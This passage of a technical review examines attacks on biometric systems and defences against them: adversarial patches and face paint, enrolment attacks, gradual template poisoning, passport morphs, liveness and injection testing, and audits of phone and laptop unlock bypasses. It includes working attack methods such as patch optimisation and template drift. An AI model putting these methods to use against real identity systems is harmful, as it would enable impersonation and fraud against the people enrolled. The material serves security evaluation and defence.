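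Among these studies, only *FIDA* tested defences on face networks against an attack designed to evade them. Most of the networks classified race, emotion or age rather than recognising people. Several detectors missed nearly every triggered picture. The detector DeDe caught all but one of 4,558, but it also rejected 4,538 of 4,741 clean pictures. To remove the backdoor, another defence trained a new network to imitate the suspect one on clean pictures. This reduced the attack success rate from more than 97% to between 3% and 46%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 11 to 14 percentage points.

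## Experiments with altered faces and an unmodified extractor

Planting a backdoor requires access to an extractor's training data or weights. An attacker without either can instead alter the face, in front of the camera or in the picture the system stores at enrolment.

### How a small change moves an embedding

Many extractors take a picture of 112 × 112 pixels in three colours, or 37,632 numbers. Suppose that changing any one of them by a single brightness level out of 256 moves the similarity to another person's template by 0.00001. Changing every number by one level at random typically moves the similarity by about 0.002, because the effects mostly cancel out. If an attacker instead changes each number in the direction that raises the similarity, the effects add up to 0.38. That could raise a stranger's similarity from 0.1 to 0.48, above many thresholds, and a human would hardly notice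 the difference in the picture.

A real network doesn't respond this evenly. But an attacker with a copy of it can create an adversarial example by calculating which way to change each pixel, making a small change, and repeating both steps.

Someone standing at a camera can't adjust single pixels, but can wear something that changes part of the face a great deal. The attacker looks for the pattern p that makes the following average as large as possible:

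average over c of cos( f(x_c + p), t )

Here x_c is the attacker's face under condition c (a given lighting, angle and distance), x_c + p is the same face with the pattern on it, f is the extractor and t is the victim's template. Averaging over many conditions keeps the pattern from working under only one of them.

This is the objective for impersonation. To evade recognition, the attacker replaces t with their own template and makes the average as small as possible. Adler noted that evasion is usually easier.

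If the attacker can't inspect the target system, they can develop the pattern using other extractors and hope that it works on the target too. They can also use the target's similarity scores, as in hill climbing.

### Glasses, patches, paint and projected light

The best-known early experiment is *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016) by Sharif, Bhagavatula, Bauer and Reiter, who printed colourful patterns on eyeglass frames. A network identified a man wearing one pair as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of the pictures. The researchers had full access to the network, which chose from a fixed list of names.

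Newer experiments have tested attacks on systems that the attacker could not inspect. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, printed a grey forehead patch, designed using only the scores from an ArcFace extractor. Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, displayed a pattern on a phone held near the mouth. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, painted stripes and chevrons on volunteers' faces. These three teams wanted to evade recognition. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System*, tried to impersonate someone else by projecting a pattern of light onto the face.

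| Study | Who took part | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaznacheev and colleagues | 10 people | Walking towards the camera, indoors and in daylight | FaceNet, which they had not used for the design, picked the wrong person in 92–99% of video frames |
| Leonenkova and colleagues | 5 people | Phone near the mouth; light and distance not reported | A commercial camera failed to identify the wearer in 56% of 125 trials |
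| Borsukiewicz and colleagues | 20 people | Constant light, two distances | Average accuracy of ten open models fell from 99.5% to 80.2% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 5 people, 5 dummy heads or masks | Fixed office light | Average match scores of 70.2%, 80.7% and 45.8% on three commercial services |

The forehead patch has the highest success rate, but FaceNet is an old extractor that is easily disturbed. On image files, covering the forehead with part of a stranger's forehead made it fail 68.2% of the time, compared with 5.7% for ArcFace. In the filmed tests, ArcFace picked the wrong person in 63% to 72% of frames, even though the patch was designed on it. (The paper's own list of limitations describes these tests as indoor only, although its results include daylight.)

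A per-frame rate also overstates how well someone evades a surveillance camera. A camera that films a person for four seconds at 25 frames per second records 100 frames, so even if the system is wrong on 92% of them, it would identify the person correctly in about eight. The per-frame rate is the right measure for a door camera that takes a single picture.

Only the phone experiment, of the three evasion tests, used a commercial product. A blank screen or a random pattern did not prevent recognition, so the effect came from the chosen pattern, not just from covering part of the face. Older patterns worked in only 24% to 28% of trials.

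Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that a simulation greatly overstated the effect of face paint. When they used an image generator to add their best pattern to photographs, the average accuracy of the ten models fell to 26.2%, but with real paint on real faces it was 80.2%. Accuracy varied widely between models, from 48.7% for one version of FaceNet to 97.2% for a small modern network. Several volunteers said they couldn't unlock their phones with Face ID while wearing the paint. The researchers suspect that phones use stricter thresholds, which make evasion easier.

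Jiang and colleagues report nearly 100% success on open extractors, but they took the best of three photographs and used the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy on LFW, which are lenient for a security system. For the commercial services they give average scores but no success rates. Another team lists thresholds of 62% for Face++ and 40% for Tencent, two of these services. The average scores for both are above these thresholds, so some of the ten faces would probably have passed, but we can't tell how many from an average.

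Evasion tests also need a comparison with undisguised faces under the same conditions. In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues, 2026), designers with no knowledge of the software proposed 120 disguises and built seven. Fourteen people wore them through a corridor, a hall and a control gate. Recognition worked poorly in the corridor and the hall, so the team ran its larger test, with 39 people, at the gate.

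Liveness detection is another obstacle for anything worn on the face, but not a reliable one. Earlier physical attacks often failed to get past it, according to *ProjAttacker* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025). However, the survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes 3D-printed adversarial shapes, worn on the face, that got past four commercial antispoofing services, two phones and two access control systems.

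### An insider who enrols in disguise

A worn pattern has to shift the attacker's embedding all the way to the victim's template, which is much easier if the template can be shifted too. In the Facial Identity Backdoor Attack (FIBA), an insider enrols while wearing a printed patch, and anyone who later wears the same patch matches the insider. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, call this a backdoor, although the attackers leave the extractor unmodified and corrupt only one entry in the template database.

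The attack exploits the extractor's reliance on a few parts of the face. When Chen and colleagues blanked out the eyes and nose in pictures of different people, the extractor produced much more similar features for them. Blanking out the mouth or cheeks had less effect. The patch covers the eye region, hiding much of what distinguishes the wearers and replacing it with features they all share. The attackers design the patch by maximising the average similarity between the insider and many strangers, all wearing it. They don't need pictures of the people who will use it.

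The team compared FIBA with an ordinary adversarial patch that tries to make any wearer match the insider's bare face. They designed both on the same extractor with the same photo collection, then tested them on five other extractors. FIBA succeeded 92% to 100% of the time, and the ordinary patch 0.2% to 85%.

They then tested printed patches with five insiders and five attackers, which gives 25 pairs. When the insiders enrolled in front of a camera, the number of pairs that matched on five commercial services was:

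| Service | Pairs matched | Average similarity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcSoft | 24 of 25 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Face++ | 24 of 25 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Alibaba | 14 of 25 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Tencent | 8 of 25 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Huawei | 2 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

The success rate on ArcSoft stayed above 95% from very dim to very bright light and above 85% with the camera up to 20 degrees to either side.

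Three access control devices with liveness detection accepted 13, 25 and 5 of the 25 pairs. (The paper gives 13 of 25 as 42%, but it is 52%.) The attackers could adjust the patch up to three times. When they also wore an ordinary face mask, which all three devices are said to support, every device accepted all 25. With the eyes patched and the mouth covered, the devices had hardly any real face left to compare. The mask result therefore reflects mask-tolerant recognition as much as the patch. Testing two strangers wearing masks and identical plain patches would be a useful comparison.

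FIBA gives attackers the same access as a trained all-to-one backdoor, and on image files the two are about equally reliable. On real faces, the sticky-note backdoor of Le Roux and colleagues worked against a complete system about 70% of the time on the same day and 20% on different days. FIBA's success rate ranged from 8% to 96% on the commercial services and from 20% to 100% on the devices without a mask. These figures come from different cameras, extractors and rules, so they don't show which attack is stronger. Chen and colleagues compare FIBA with trained backdoors by rating their properties, not by measurement.

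FIBA requires no access to training, so a student or employee could attempt it. It is also easier to undo than a trained backdoor, because the operator only has to delete the insider's template rather than replace the network.

Supervised enrolment is the obvious defence, because a member of staff who watches the insider enrol will see the patterned patch around the eyes. But Chen and colleagues surveyed 73 users of face recognition and found that supervision at enrolment was rare and that many systems let people upload a picture from home. For those systems, the researchers suggest liveness checks that ask the user to move, and software that looks for patches. They also want devices to ask people to take off their masks.

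### Training the extractor to resist

A developer can also try to make the extractor itself harder to fool through adversarial training, in which a program alters faces during training and the network learns to give each altered face the embedding of the original person. This takes a lot of computation, and it prepares the network mainly for the kinds of alteration used in training.

Chen and colleagues tried a version of robust training designed for FIBA. The program repeatedly looked for a small change that would make different people's faces look alike to the network, then trained the network to tell them apart despite the change. At first the similarity between people wearing the patch fell. As training continued, accuracy on ordinary faces also fell, slowly and then rapidly, and the similarity between patch wearers rose again, because a network that can no longer tell people apart can't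 resist the patch either. The team tried this on one extractor, so other methods may do better, but for now robust training is a weaker defence against FIBA than having a person watch the enrolment.

General improvements in recognition networks have helped more against evasion. In the face paint experiment, the largest conventional network and all three transformers, a newer type of network, stayed above 90% accuracy without special training against such patterns.

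### Leading a template step by step

Faces change with age, so some systems update a user's template after each successful login. Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2020) showed in *Biometric Backdoors* that an attacker can exploit these updates without an insider's help.

Suppose embeddings lie on a circle, with the victim's template at 0 degrees and the attacker's bare face at 80. The system accepts any sample within 50 degrees of the template, then moves the template halfway towards it. The system would reject the attacker's bare face, so the attacker wears a pattern that shifts their embedding to 40 degrees. The system accepts this sample and moves the template to 20. A second pattern shifts the attacker's embedding to 60 degrees, which is 40 from the new template, so the system accepts it and moves the template to 40.

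The attacker's bare face, at 80 degrees, is now only 40 degrees from the template, so the attacker no longer needs a disguise. The victim, at 0, is also 40 degrees from the template and can still log in, so nothing seems wrong. In practice, the victim's own logins pull the template back toward the victim's face, so the attacker may need more steps.

When the attacker had a copy of the extractor, the simulated attack succeeded more than 70% of the time with fewer than ten altered samples. The success rate was about 15% when the attacker had no copy and used patterns made on other extractors. The first step is the hardest because the attacker has to pass as the victim once before the system makes any update.

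The researchers also tested a way to detect the attack. The attacker's samples all push the template in the same direction, while genuine samples scatter around it. A program that measures this consistency caught more than 99% of attacks by the second altered sample. But a new beard or a pair of glasses can also push a template in one direction. For legitimate changes like these, the equal error rate (the error rate at the setting where false alarms and misses are equally common) was between 7% and 14%. If everyday updates were that hard to judge, a user whose template changed daily would cause a false alarm every week or two. A system could handle these alarms by skipping the suspicious update and leaving the account open.

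A simpler check is to keep the original template and limit how far the current one may drift from it. In the example, a limit of 25 degrees would allow the first update and block the second, leaving the attacker's bare face 60 degrees away. However, a user whose face really has changed must enrol again, preferably with someone watching.

### One photograph for two people

A face morph blends photographs of two people into one picture meant to match both. In *The Magic Passport* (2014), Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni described the danger morphs pose for passports and reported that commercial recognition software matched the morphs to both people.

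In many countries, applicants bring or upload their own passport photograph. Someone wanted by the police could blend their face with that of an accomplice who has a clean record, and the accomplice could apply with the blended photograph. It looks enough like the accomplice for an official to accept it. The passport is genuine, with a valid chip and signature, and the wanted person can use it at an automatic gate.

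Matching two people is much easier than matching many, as with master-face backdoors. The same 1/√n formula gives a point midway between two strangers' embeddings a similarity of about 0.71 with each, but a point equally close to ten strangers' embeddings only about 0.32. This fits a result Chen and colleagues quote for another enrolment attack, which blends the features of several known attackers and hardly works once there are ten.

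An actual morph may fall short of the midpoint. *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition* (2026) therefore separately counts how often a morph matches the more similar and the less similar of the two people. The rate for the less similar person matters more, because the attack fails if either person is rejected. In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) made morphs with ordinary software and tested five extractors at a false match rate (FMR) of 5%. Between 0% and 29.5% of the morphs matched both people. A criminal would succeed more often by choosing a similar-looking accomplice and retouching the picture by hand.

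Morph detectors come in two types. A single-image detector looks for traces of blending in the photograph alone, so a passport office can use it on an application. A differential detector compares the suspect photograph with a trusted one, such as a live picture taken at the border. *Face Re-morphing* (2026) reports the two error rates from the international standard, which are the share of morphs that the detector classifies as genuine and the share of genuine pictures that it classifies as morphs.

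NIST summarised its tests of morph detectors in guidelines published in 2025. With 1% of genuine pictures wrongly flagged, single-image detectors caught up to 100% of morphs made with software covered in their training, but the rate could fall well below 40% for morphs made with unfamiliar software. Differential detectors were more consistent, catching between 72% and 90%.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka found the same unevenness in a small experiment. They trained four single-image detectors on the same pictures and set them to a false alarm rate of 3%. Two detectors caught all the digital morphs, one missed 40% of them and one missed all of them.

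The researchers also blended faces optically, by reflecting a second face off a pane of glass in front of the camera, and the detectors missed 16% to 61% of these pictures. However, the blends were poor impersonations, and no extractor matched more than 7.3% of frames to the intended person at an FMR of 1%. The claim that the attack also defeats liveness detection is weaker still, because the researchers photographed faces on a laptop screen instead of people. The three liveness detectors, which are meant to reject faces on screens, accepted about 90% to 95% of these pictures even without the reflection.

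When applicants submit passport photographs on paper, printing and scanning can blur the traces that a single-image detector relies on, and *Printed and Scanned* (2026) describes these detectors as fragile under such conditions. An attacker may also use an adversarial example instead of blending faces. *AdvFaceGAN* alters a photograph of one person until it also matches a second person, and its tests included three commercial recognition services.

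Even a good detector would mostly raise false alarms. If one application in 10,000 contains a morph, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of genuine pictures will raise false alarms on about 100 honest applicants for each morph it could catch. This is practical for a passport office only if an alarm leads to a quick second look, such as a request to come in for a new photograph.

Taking every photograph live at the passport office prevents applicants from submitting morphs, because they never handle the file. It does not address morphs in passports already in circulation, many of which remain valid for ten years. To detect those, border control has to rely on differential detection, which compares the passport photograph with a trusted live picture of the traveller.

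## Independent tests of defences against fake fingers, fake faces and injected video

An attacker who wears a patch or holds up a photograph usually has to get past liveness detection as well as the matcher. Companies that sell liveness detection publish error rates from their own tests, for which they choose the fakes, the volunteers and the lighting. In an independent test, an outside body makes these choices.

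### What liveness detection measures

Liveness detection relies on physical differences between living tissue and a fake. Software can examine fine details of a fingertip, such as the pores and the edges of the ridges, which a mould tends to blur. Sweat from the pores spreads along the ridges, so two pictures of a live finger taken a few seconds apart differ slightly, while a fake usually looks the same in both. Some fingerprint readers have extra hardware that measures how the finger conducts electricity, or how light of different colours scatters beneath the skin.

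Software can check a face image for the ink dots of a printed photograph or the pixel grid of a screen. A depth camera can show that both are flat. Skin also reflects light differently from paper, plastic or glass, so some systems flash colours from the phone's screen and check the reflection. Others require the person to blink or turn their head. Systems that require such interaction are called active, and those that only analyse a picture or video are called passive.

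Each check works against particular fakes. A depth camera stops a printed photograph, but a moulded mask has depth too, and someone wearing one can turn their head when asked.

### Two error rates and the worst fake

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing liveness detection, defines two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users that it rejects as attacks. Neither rate is very informative alone, because a detector could achieve an APCER of zero by rejecting everybody.

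Under the standard, laboratories calculate the APCER separately for each type of fake. Suppose a laboratory tries five types 200 times each. The detector accepts 92 moulded masks and 2 each of printed photographs, pictures on a screen, replayed videos and paper masks. In total it accepts 100 of 1,000 attacks, an average of 10%. But an attacker who knows these results will choose the moulded mask, which works 92 times out of 200, or 46% of the time. If three tries were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.54³, or 84%.

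The average also changes with the mix of fakes. If the laboratory added 9,000 printed photographs and the detector rejected them all, the average would fall from 10% to 1%, but the moulded mask would get past the detector as often as before.

To impersonate someone, a fake must also match the victim's template. Testers therefore use another measure, the impostor attack presentation accept rate, which is the share of attacks that get past both liveness detection and the matcher. If the matcher accepted half of the moulded masks that passed as live, this rate would be 23%.

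### Fake fingers

In *Impact of Artificial "Gummy" Fingers on Fingerprint Systems* (2002), Matsumoto and colleagues tried soft moulded fingers on 11 fingerprint devices. Each device accepted them in at least two-thirds of attempts. Some of the fakes were made from a print left on a surface, so the attacker didn't need the owner's help.

Eighteen years later, Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, tested fake fingers on phones, laptops and other devices. Its report, *Fingerprint cloning: Myth or reality?* (2020), says that on the devices the fakes could fool, they worked about 80% of the time on average. They never worked on the Windows laptops or on two encrypted USB drives. The researchers had a small budget and warned that a better-funded attacker might still fool these devices.

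The International Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet) has compared detectors since 2009 by running each team's software on the same images of live and fake fingers. According to slides by CITeR (2025), a biometrics research centre, the organisers of the LivDet competitions have shared more than 100,000 images with other researchers. Tests on these published images can overstate how well a detector works on new ones, because developers may have trained on them.

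For the ninth edition, the organisers used new images and provided no training data, so each team had to find its own. *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three programs that work with ordinary contact readers. One came from the Brazilian university UNIFESP, and the others from the companies Dermalog and JIIOV Technology. Two optical readers supplied 3,500 images of live fingers and 9,260 of fakes. Some of the fakes were made with the cooperation of the finger's owner, and others from prints left on a phone screen.

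The table shows the liveness results from the part of the competition that scored accuracy, speed and compact features. Each range covers the two readers.

| Program | Live fingers rejected | Fakes accepted, owner cooperated | Fakes accepted, from phone-screen prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIFESP | 2.2–13.3% | 8.2–15.4% | 13.2–28.1% |
| Dermalog | 0.9–1.8% | 1.2–3.3% | 40.3–57.5% |
| JIIOV | 0.9–1.8% | 6.6–7.1% | 46.2–48.8% |

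The two company programs detected the traditional fakes well but accepted roughly half of the phone-screen fakes. Their overall accuracy of 83% to 85% does not show this difference. The phone-screen fakes are also the more realistic threat, since few victims would help an attacker copy their finger.

Orrù and colleagues conclude that detecting unfamiliar fakes is still unsolved. The competition can't precisely measure how well programs detect them, because the teams chose their own training data. All three used images from earlier LivDet competitions, so some of the fakes may have been less new to one program than to another.

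In another part of the competition, the programs had to combine liveness detection with matching. JIIOV's program accepted 16.5% of attacks and refused 19.2% of genuine users. UNIFESP's accepted only 0.2% of attacks, but it refused 99.7% of genuine users, too many for practical use.

Dermalog's program accepted 50.7% of attacks in this part. Its liveness check alone passed 96% of the fakes, including 98% of those made with the owner's cooperation. It had caught nearly all of the latter in the other part. Both parts used the same kinds of fakes, so one of the two versions of the program probably scaled its scores wrongly. The 96% is therefore poor evidence of how well Dermalog's method recognises fakes.

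A detector can fail on an unfamiliar camera as well as on an unfamiliar fake. LivDet2025 included a test on photos of fingers taken with four phone models, and only Dermalog entered a program for it. The program correctly classified 96% to almost 100% of images from the three phones that also appeared in its training data. On images from the fourth phone, a Huawei, it accepted hardly any fakes but rejected 93% of live fingers.

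The organisers also altered images of fake fingers until their own network classified them as live, then tested the altered images on the competitors' programs. For one material, the share of fakes that JIIOV's program accepted rose from 31% to 78%. UNIFESP's program usually accepted fewer fakes than before, and Dermalog's often failed to process the images, which in practice means a rejection. Because the alterations were digital, an attacker would have to inject the images or find a way to reproduce the changes on a physical fake.

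European Union funds and German federal and state ministries paid for part of the work. The organisers published every result under the competitor's name, including the poor ones. The main weakness is the small number of entries. Dermalog, one of the three competitors, also made one of the two readers and trained its software on its own images from that reader. LivDet2025 tested only software, so it did not measure how well a reader with extra hardware for electrical or optical measurements would perform.

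### Fake faces

LivDet also covers faces in some years, but CITeR lists only fingerprints and irises for 2025. The most useful recent evidence on faces comes from US government tests.

NIST (2023) tested passive software on ordinary two-dimensional pictures and videos. Developers voluntarily submitted 82 programs, and the fakes ranged from a photograph held up to the camera to elaborate masks. Some programs caught two or three types of attack reliably, but none caught every type. The test did not include depth cameras or other special hardware, which may stop fakes that software alone misses.

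The US Department of Homeland Security tests systems for remote identity checks, in which people prove who they are by sending a selfie and a picture of an identity document. An early round included 21 liveness systems, about 660 people and more than 1,200 attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Facephi, a company that took part, describes three classes of fakes: printed or displayed pictures; paper masks and replayed videos; and sophisticated, expensive fakes that need special equipment.

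According to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, the department set a benchmark of less than 3% for both error rates and recorded an average as well as the worst result among the phones. If a system gave no answer, that counted as an error for a genuine user but not for an attack, which is fair as long as the service treats a missing answer as a refusal.

Rejecting genuine users is a serious problem for a public service, because they may lose access to a benefit. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial passive systems on pictures of 634 paid volunteers. The team came from the department and a laboratory run by the contractor SAIC. The suppliers had configured their systems to reject 1% of genuine users.

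In office light, seven of the nine systems rejected fewer than 3% of users on each of three phone models. When an app took the picture automatically, without help from staff, only four did. In dim light, only one did. One system rejected nobody in office light, but in dim light it rejected 66% of users with an iPhone 14 and 4% with a Samsung Galaxy S22. Averaging over the phones would have hidden this difference between them, just as averaging over fakes hides one that fools the system.

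Howard and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate that a typical system's rejection rate would rise from 1.4% in office light to 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in dim light. The framing and the colour of the light changed along with the capture method, so any of these changes could have contributed to the first increase. The study contained no attacks, so the one system that worked well in all conditions may simply have been lenient.

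A later Homeland Security test, the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), measured both error rates. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* summarises the results for six active and 12 passive systems. Three active systems but only one passive system accepted few enough attacks to meet the department's standard. Eight passive systems met the standard for genuine users, so most of the 12 were convenient but accepted too many attacks.

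The department published the results without names, but several companies identified themselves. The table shows three of them.

| Company | Type of system | Genuine users rejected | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identy.io | Active | 6% | 0% |
| Idemia Public Security | Active | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| Paravision | Passive | Under 0.5% | 1.7% |

Companies with good results have more reason to identify themselves, so these three don't represent the market. Aware also identified itself, although its passive system didn't meet the standard for attacks, as Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports. The published results show that 11 of 12 passive systems accepted too many attacks, but buyers can't find out which ones unless the companies name themselves.

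Identy.io's press release, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), reports in its headline that the system accepted none of the attacks. The system also rejected 6% of genuine users, just above the Department of Homeland Security's limit of 5%. At that rate, a service with 10,000 genuine applicants would reject about 600 on their first attempt.

A rate of zero also needs the number of attempts beside it. If a detector stops all of n attacks, its true acceptance rate could still be as high as about

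3 / n

with 95% confidence. A perfect score in 30 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 10%, and a perfect score in 300 with about 1%. This calculation applies only to the kinds of fake in the test. Researchers keep adding new ones, such as the masks in *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025), a collection for testing how well detectors cope with unfamiliar fakes.

### Video that bypasses the camera

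The best liveness detectors easily recognise a screen held up to the camera, so attackers bypass the camera and inject the video instead. Kévin Carta of the testing company CLR Labs made this point to members of the European Association for Biometrics, according to Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*.

An app or web page gets pictures from the operating system, not directly from the camera's sensor, and sends them to the company's server. An attacker who controls the device can have another program supply the pictures, run the app on a simulated phone, or change the message to the server. If nothing checks where the pictures came from, the server treats them as if they came from the camera.

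Suppose an attacker has a recording of the victim from a video call. If the attacker played it on a screen in front of a camera, liveness detection could find the pixel grid, the glare of the glass and the flat surface. An injected recording has none of these signs. It shows real skin and natural blinking because the victim was in front of a camera when it was made, so a detector that classifies the face as live is correct about the recording, even though the recording is old.

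A deepfake is a synthetic video, for example one that puts the victim's face on the attacker's moving head. It may contain errors around the hair or teeth, or subtler traces of the program that generated it. These flaws differ from the traces of paper, screens and masks, so a detector trained only on physical fakes may miss them. A deepfake generated in real time can also respond to a prompt to turn the head, because it follows the attacker's movements.

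### Defences against injection

An unpredictable challenge makes an old recording very unlikely to work. For example, the phone's screen might flash a sequence of six colours, each chosen at random from four, while the camera films their reflection on the face. There are 4^6 = 4,096 possible sequences, so an old recording has a 1 in 4,096 chance of matching the next challenge. A deepfake program could try to add the right reflections in real time, and the defence then depends on whether the program can do so quickly and accurately enough.

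Signed capture uses cryptography to show that a picture came from a particular camera. The server sends a fresh random number to the camera or phone, where a protected chip hashes the number together with the new picture and signs the hash with a secret key that never leaves the chip. The server then checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed a pixel, because the hash no longer matches, or if anyone sends an old picture, because it was signed with a different random number.

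The signature shows which camera took the picture, but not what was in front of it. A camera will also sign a picture of a mask, so the system still needs liveness detection. An attacker who extracts the key from a single chip can sign anything. Many ordinary webcams have no such chip, so a bank that accepts customers with any laptop can't insist on signed capture.

Device attestation is more widely available but gives a weaker guarantee. A protected chip signs a statement about the device, such as whether it is a real phone and runs the original operating system and app. This can expose a simulated phone or an altered app. However, the statement does not cover individual pictures, so an attacker who can change them without changing anything the chip checks can still get through.

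A service can also analyse the pictures for signs of synthesis. This works on any device but, like other detectors, it may miss future deepfakes that leave different traces. It also can't detect an injected recording of the real victim, because the recording isn't synthetic.

The table compares the defences by how they work in principle. "Partly" means the result depends on the quality of the fake or the detector.

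| Defence | Injected old recording | Injected real-time deepfake | Mask in front of the real camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liveness detection on the picture | Often misses it | Partly | Partly |
| Unpredictable challenge | Stops it | Partly | Partly |
| Signed capture | Stops it | Stops it | No effect |
| Device attestation | Partly | Partly | No effect |
| Detection of synthetic pictures | No effect | Partly | No effect |

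No single method defends against every attack in the table. A service that combines signed capture with good liveness detection comes closest, provided its customers have suitable devices.

### How laboratories test injection detection

The European standards body CEN provisionally approved CEN/TS 18099, its specification for detecting injection attacks, in October 2024. The approval lasts for an initial three years, after which the specification may become a full European standard. A laboratory that follows it tries to inject false pictures or videos and checks that the system accepts genuine users.

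The 2026 edition leaves presentation attacks to ISO/IEC 30107, so a product that passes could still accept a printed photograph. It also doesn't evaluate how well a manufacturer has built cryptographic protection such as a secure chip. A pass is therefore little evidence of how hard it would be to extract the key on which signed capture depends, and a buyer would need a separate security evaluation for that. The edition also excludes false pictures that the system rejects for poor quality, presumably to prevent a product from earning credit for blocking a blurred deepfake.

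An international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, will build on the European one. Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* explains that ISO formed a joint group from its biometrics and computer security committees because injection involves both subjects. The group circulated a first working draft in April 2025, and publication is planned for 2027. The standard will probably grade attacks by difficulty, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. Such grades would help buyers because blocking a simple replay proves much less than blocking an attack that took an expert weeks to prepare.

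ISO is also preparing a standard for testing deepfake detection, ISO/IEC 26655. It would make results comparable between laboratories, which matters because a detector can do very well on deepfakes made with a familiar program and badly on those made with other programs.

NIST's identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, set requirements for services rather than describing a laboratory test. The final version of 2025 requires remote identity services to take technical measures against injection, such as detecting simulated cameras and devices, to increase confidence that a picture comes from a genuine sensor. The guidelines also address forged media, so a service can't rely on liveness detection alone.

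In September 2026, Homeland Security expanded RIVR to cover deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). Newsroom America lists separate tracks for document checks, selfie matching, attack detection and sharing deepfake data. If the department again publishes error rates for every system, the expanded test could provide the broad comparison that injection detection still lacks.

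For now, most of the evidence comes from laboratories that evaluate one product at a time. The US laboratory iBeta began offering tests based on the European specification in June 2026, with attacks at up to three levels of difficulty, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). Mayhew (2026) reports in *Accredited testing lab options grow as IAD providers seek edge* that more laboratories had qualified to run such tests by September.

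In October, a product from Idemia Public Security blocked every attack in an evaluation by the laboratory BixeLab, according to Burt (2026), in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*. The 3/n rule applies here too, so a buyer should ask how many attacks BixeLab tried and how difficult they were. The buyer should also look at the company's results for presentation attacks. Its active system accepted 3.3% of them in RIVR.

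These evaluations are independent in that the laboratory carries out the attacks, but its customer is normally the company that makes the product. The company can announce a pass, or fix a product that fails and try again without telling anyone, so public announcements can't show how many products fail. LivDet avoids this problem by publishing every entry by name, and RIVR partly avoids it by publishing every result anonymously.

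Even a test that publishes everything would probably miss a backdoored antispoofer.

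## Audits of products in use and records of fraud

Product audits and fraud records document attacks outside the laboratory at four points in the IBM model: the sensor (point 1), the link behind it (point 2), the template database (point 6) and the final decision (point 8). The closest example to a replaced extractor (point 3) is a demonstration by security researchers on Dell laptops.

### Five audits of phones and PCs

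Chen and He (2023), in *BrutePrint*, tested fingerprint unlocking on phones. The other four audits concern Windows PCs, and most examined Windows Hello, Microsoft's system for logging in without a password. Tsarfati (2021), working for the security company CyberArk, tested Windows Hello's face login in *Bypassing Windows Hello Without Masks or Plastic Surgery*. In 2023 the company Blackwing Intelligence and a Microsoft research team tested Windows Hello's fingerprint login, according to SecurityWeek's *Windows Hello Fingerprint Authentication Bypassed on Popular Laptops*. Insinuator's *Windows Hello for Business* (2025), a post on the German security company ERNW's blog, describes an attack on stored face templates. In 2025 Talos, the Cisco group that had tested fake fingers in 2020, examined a security board in Dell laptops.

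| Audit | Products | What failed | Access needed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and He | 10 phones | Attempt limit and sensor link (point 2) | The opened phone, for up to several hours | Count errors and encrypt the link (proposed) |
| Tsarfati | Windows Hello face login | Trust in the camera (point 2) | The PC, custom hardware and an infrared picture of the user | Microsoft update of July 2021 |
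| Blackwing | 3 laptops | Line from reader to laptop (point 8) | The laptop | Authenticated link, switched off on two of the three |
| ERNW | Face login in Windows Hello for Business | Template database (point 6) | Administrator rights | Optional security mode |
| Talos | Security board used in over 100 Dell models | Firmware (point 3, 5 or 8) | A user account or the opened laptop | New firmware and drivers from Dell |

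None of these attacks works against a stranger over the internet unless the attacker already has some access. They threaten people whose devices are stolen and companies with dishonest administrators more than the general public.

### Unlimited tries on a phone

Phones usually allow about five failed attempts before they require a pause or a passcode. Chen and He got past this limit on all ten phones they tested.

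A phone takes several images during one press of the finger and unlocks if any of them matches. If a technical error interrupts the attempt, the phone cancels it without counting a failure, so that a passing fault doesn't lock out the owner. By causing such errors, an attacker could get unlimited tries on the six Android phones. The two Huawei phones had a different flaw, in that they kept comparing fingerprints while they were supposed to be locked, and their behaviour revealed which print had matched. The two iPhones seemed to keep track of errors, and the attack raised their limit only from five tries to 15.

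Extra tries help little if each one requires another real finger. At a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 50,000, which Chen and He give as the maximum for phones, 15 tries with real fingers have only a 0.03% chance of success. The attack became practical because the eight other phones sent images from the sensor to the processor without encryption. An attacker who opened the phone could insert a circuit board that replaced each image with one from a collection, using equipment that cost about $15 in all. The iPhones encrypt this link, and the researchers couldn't replace the images.

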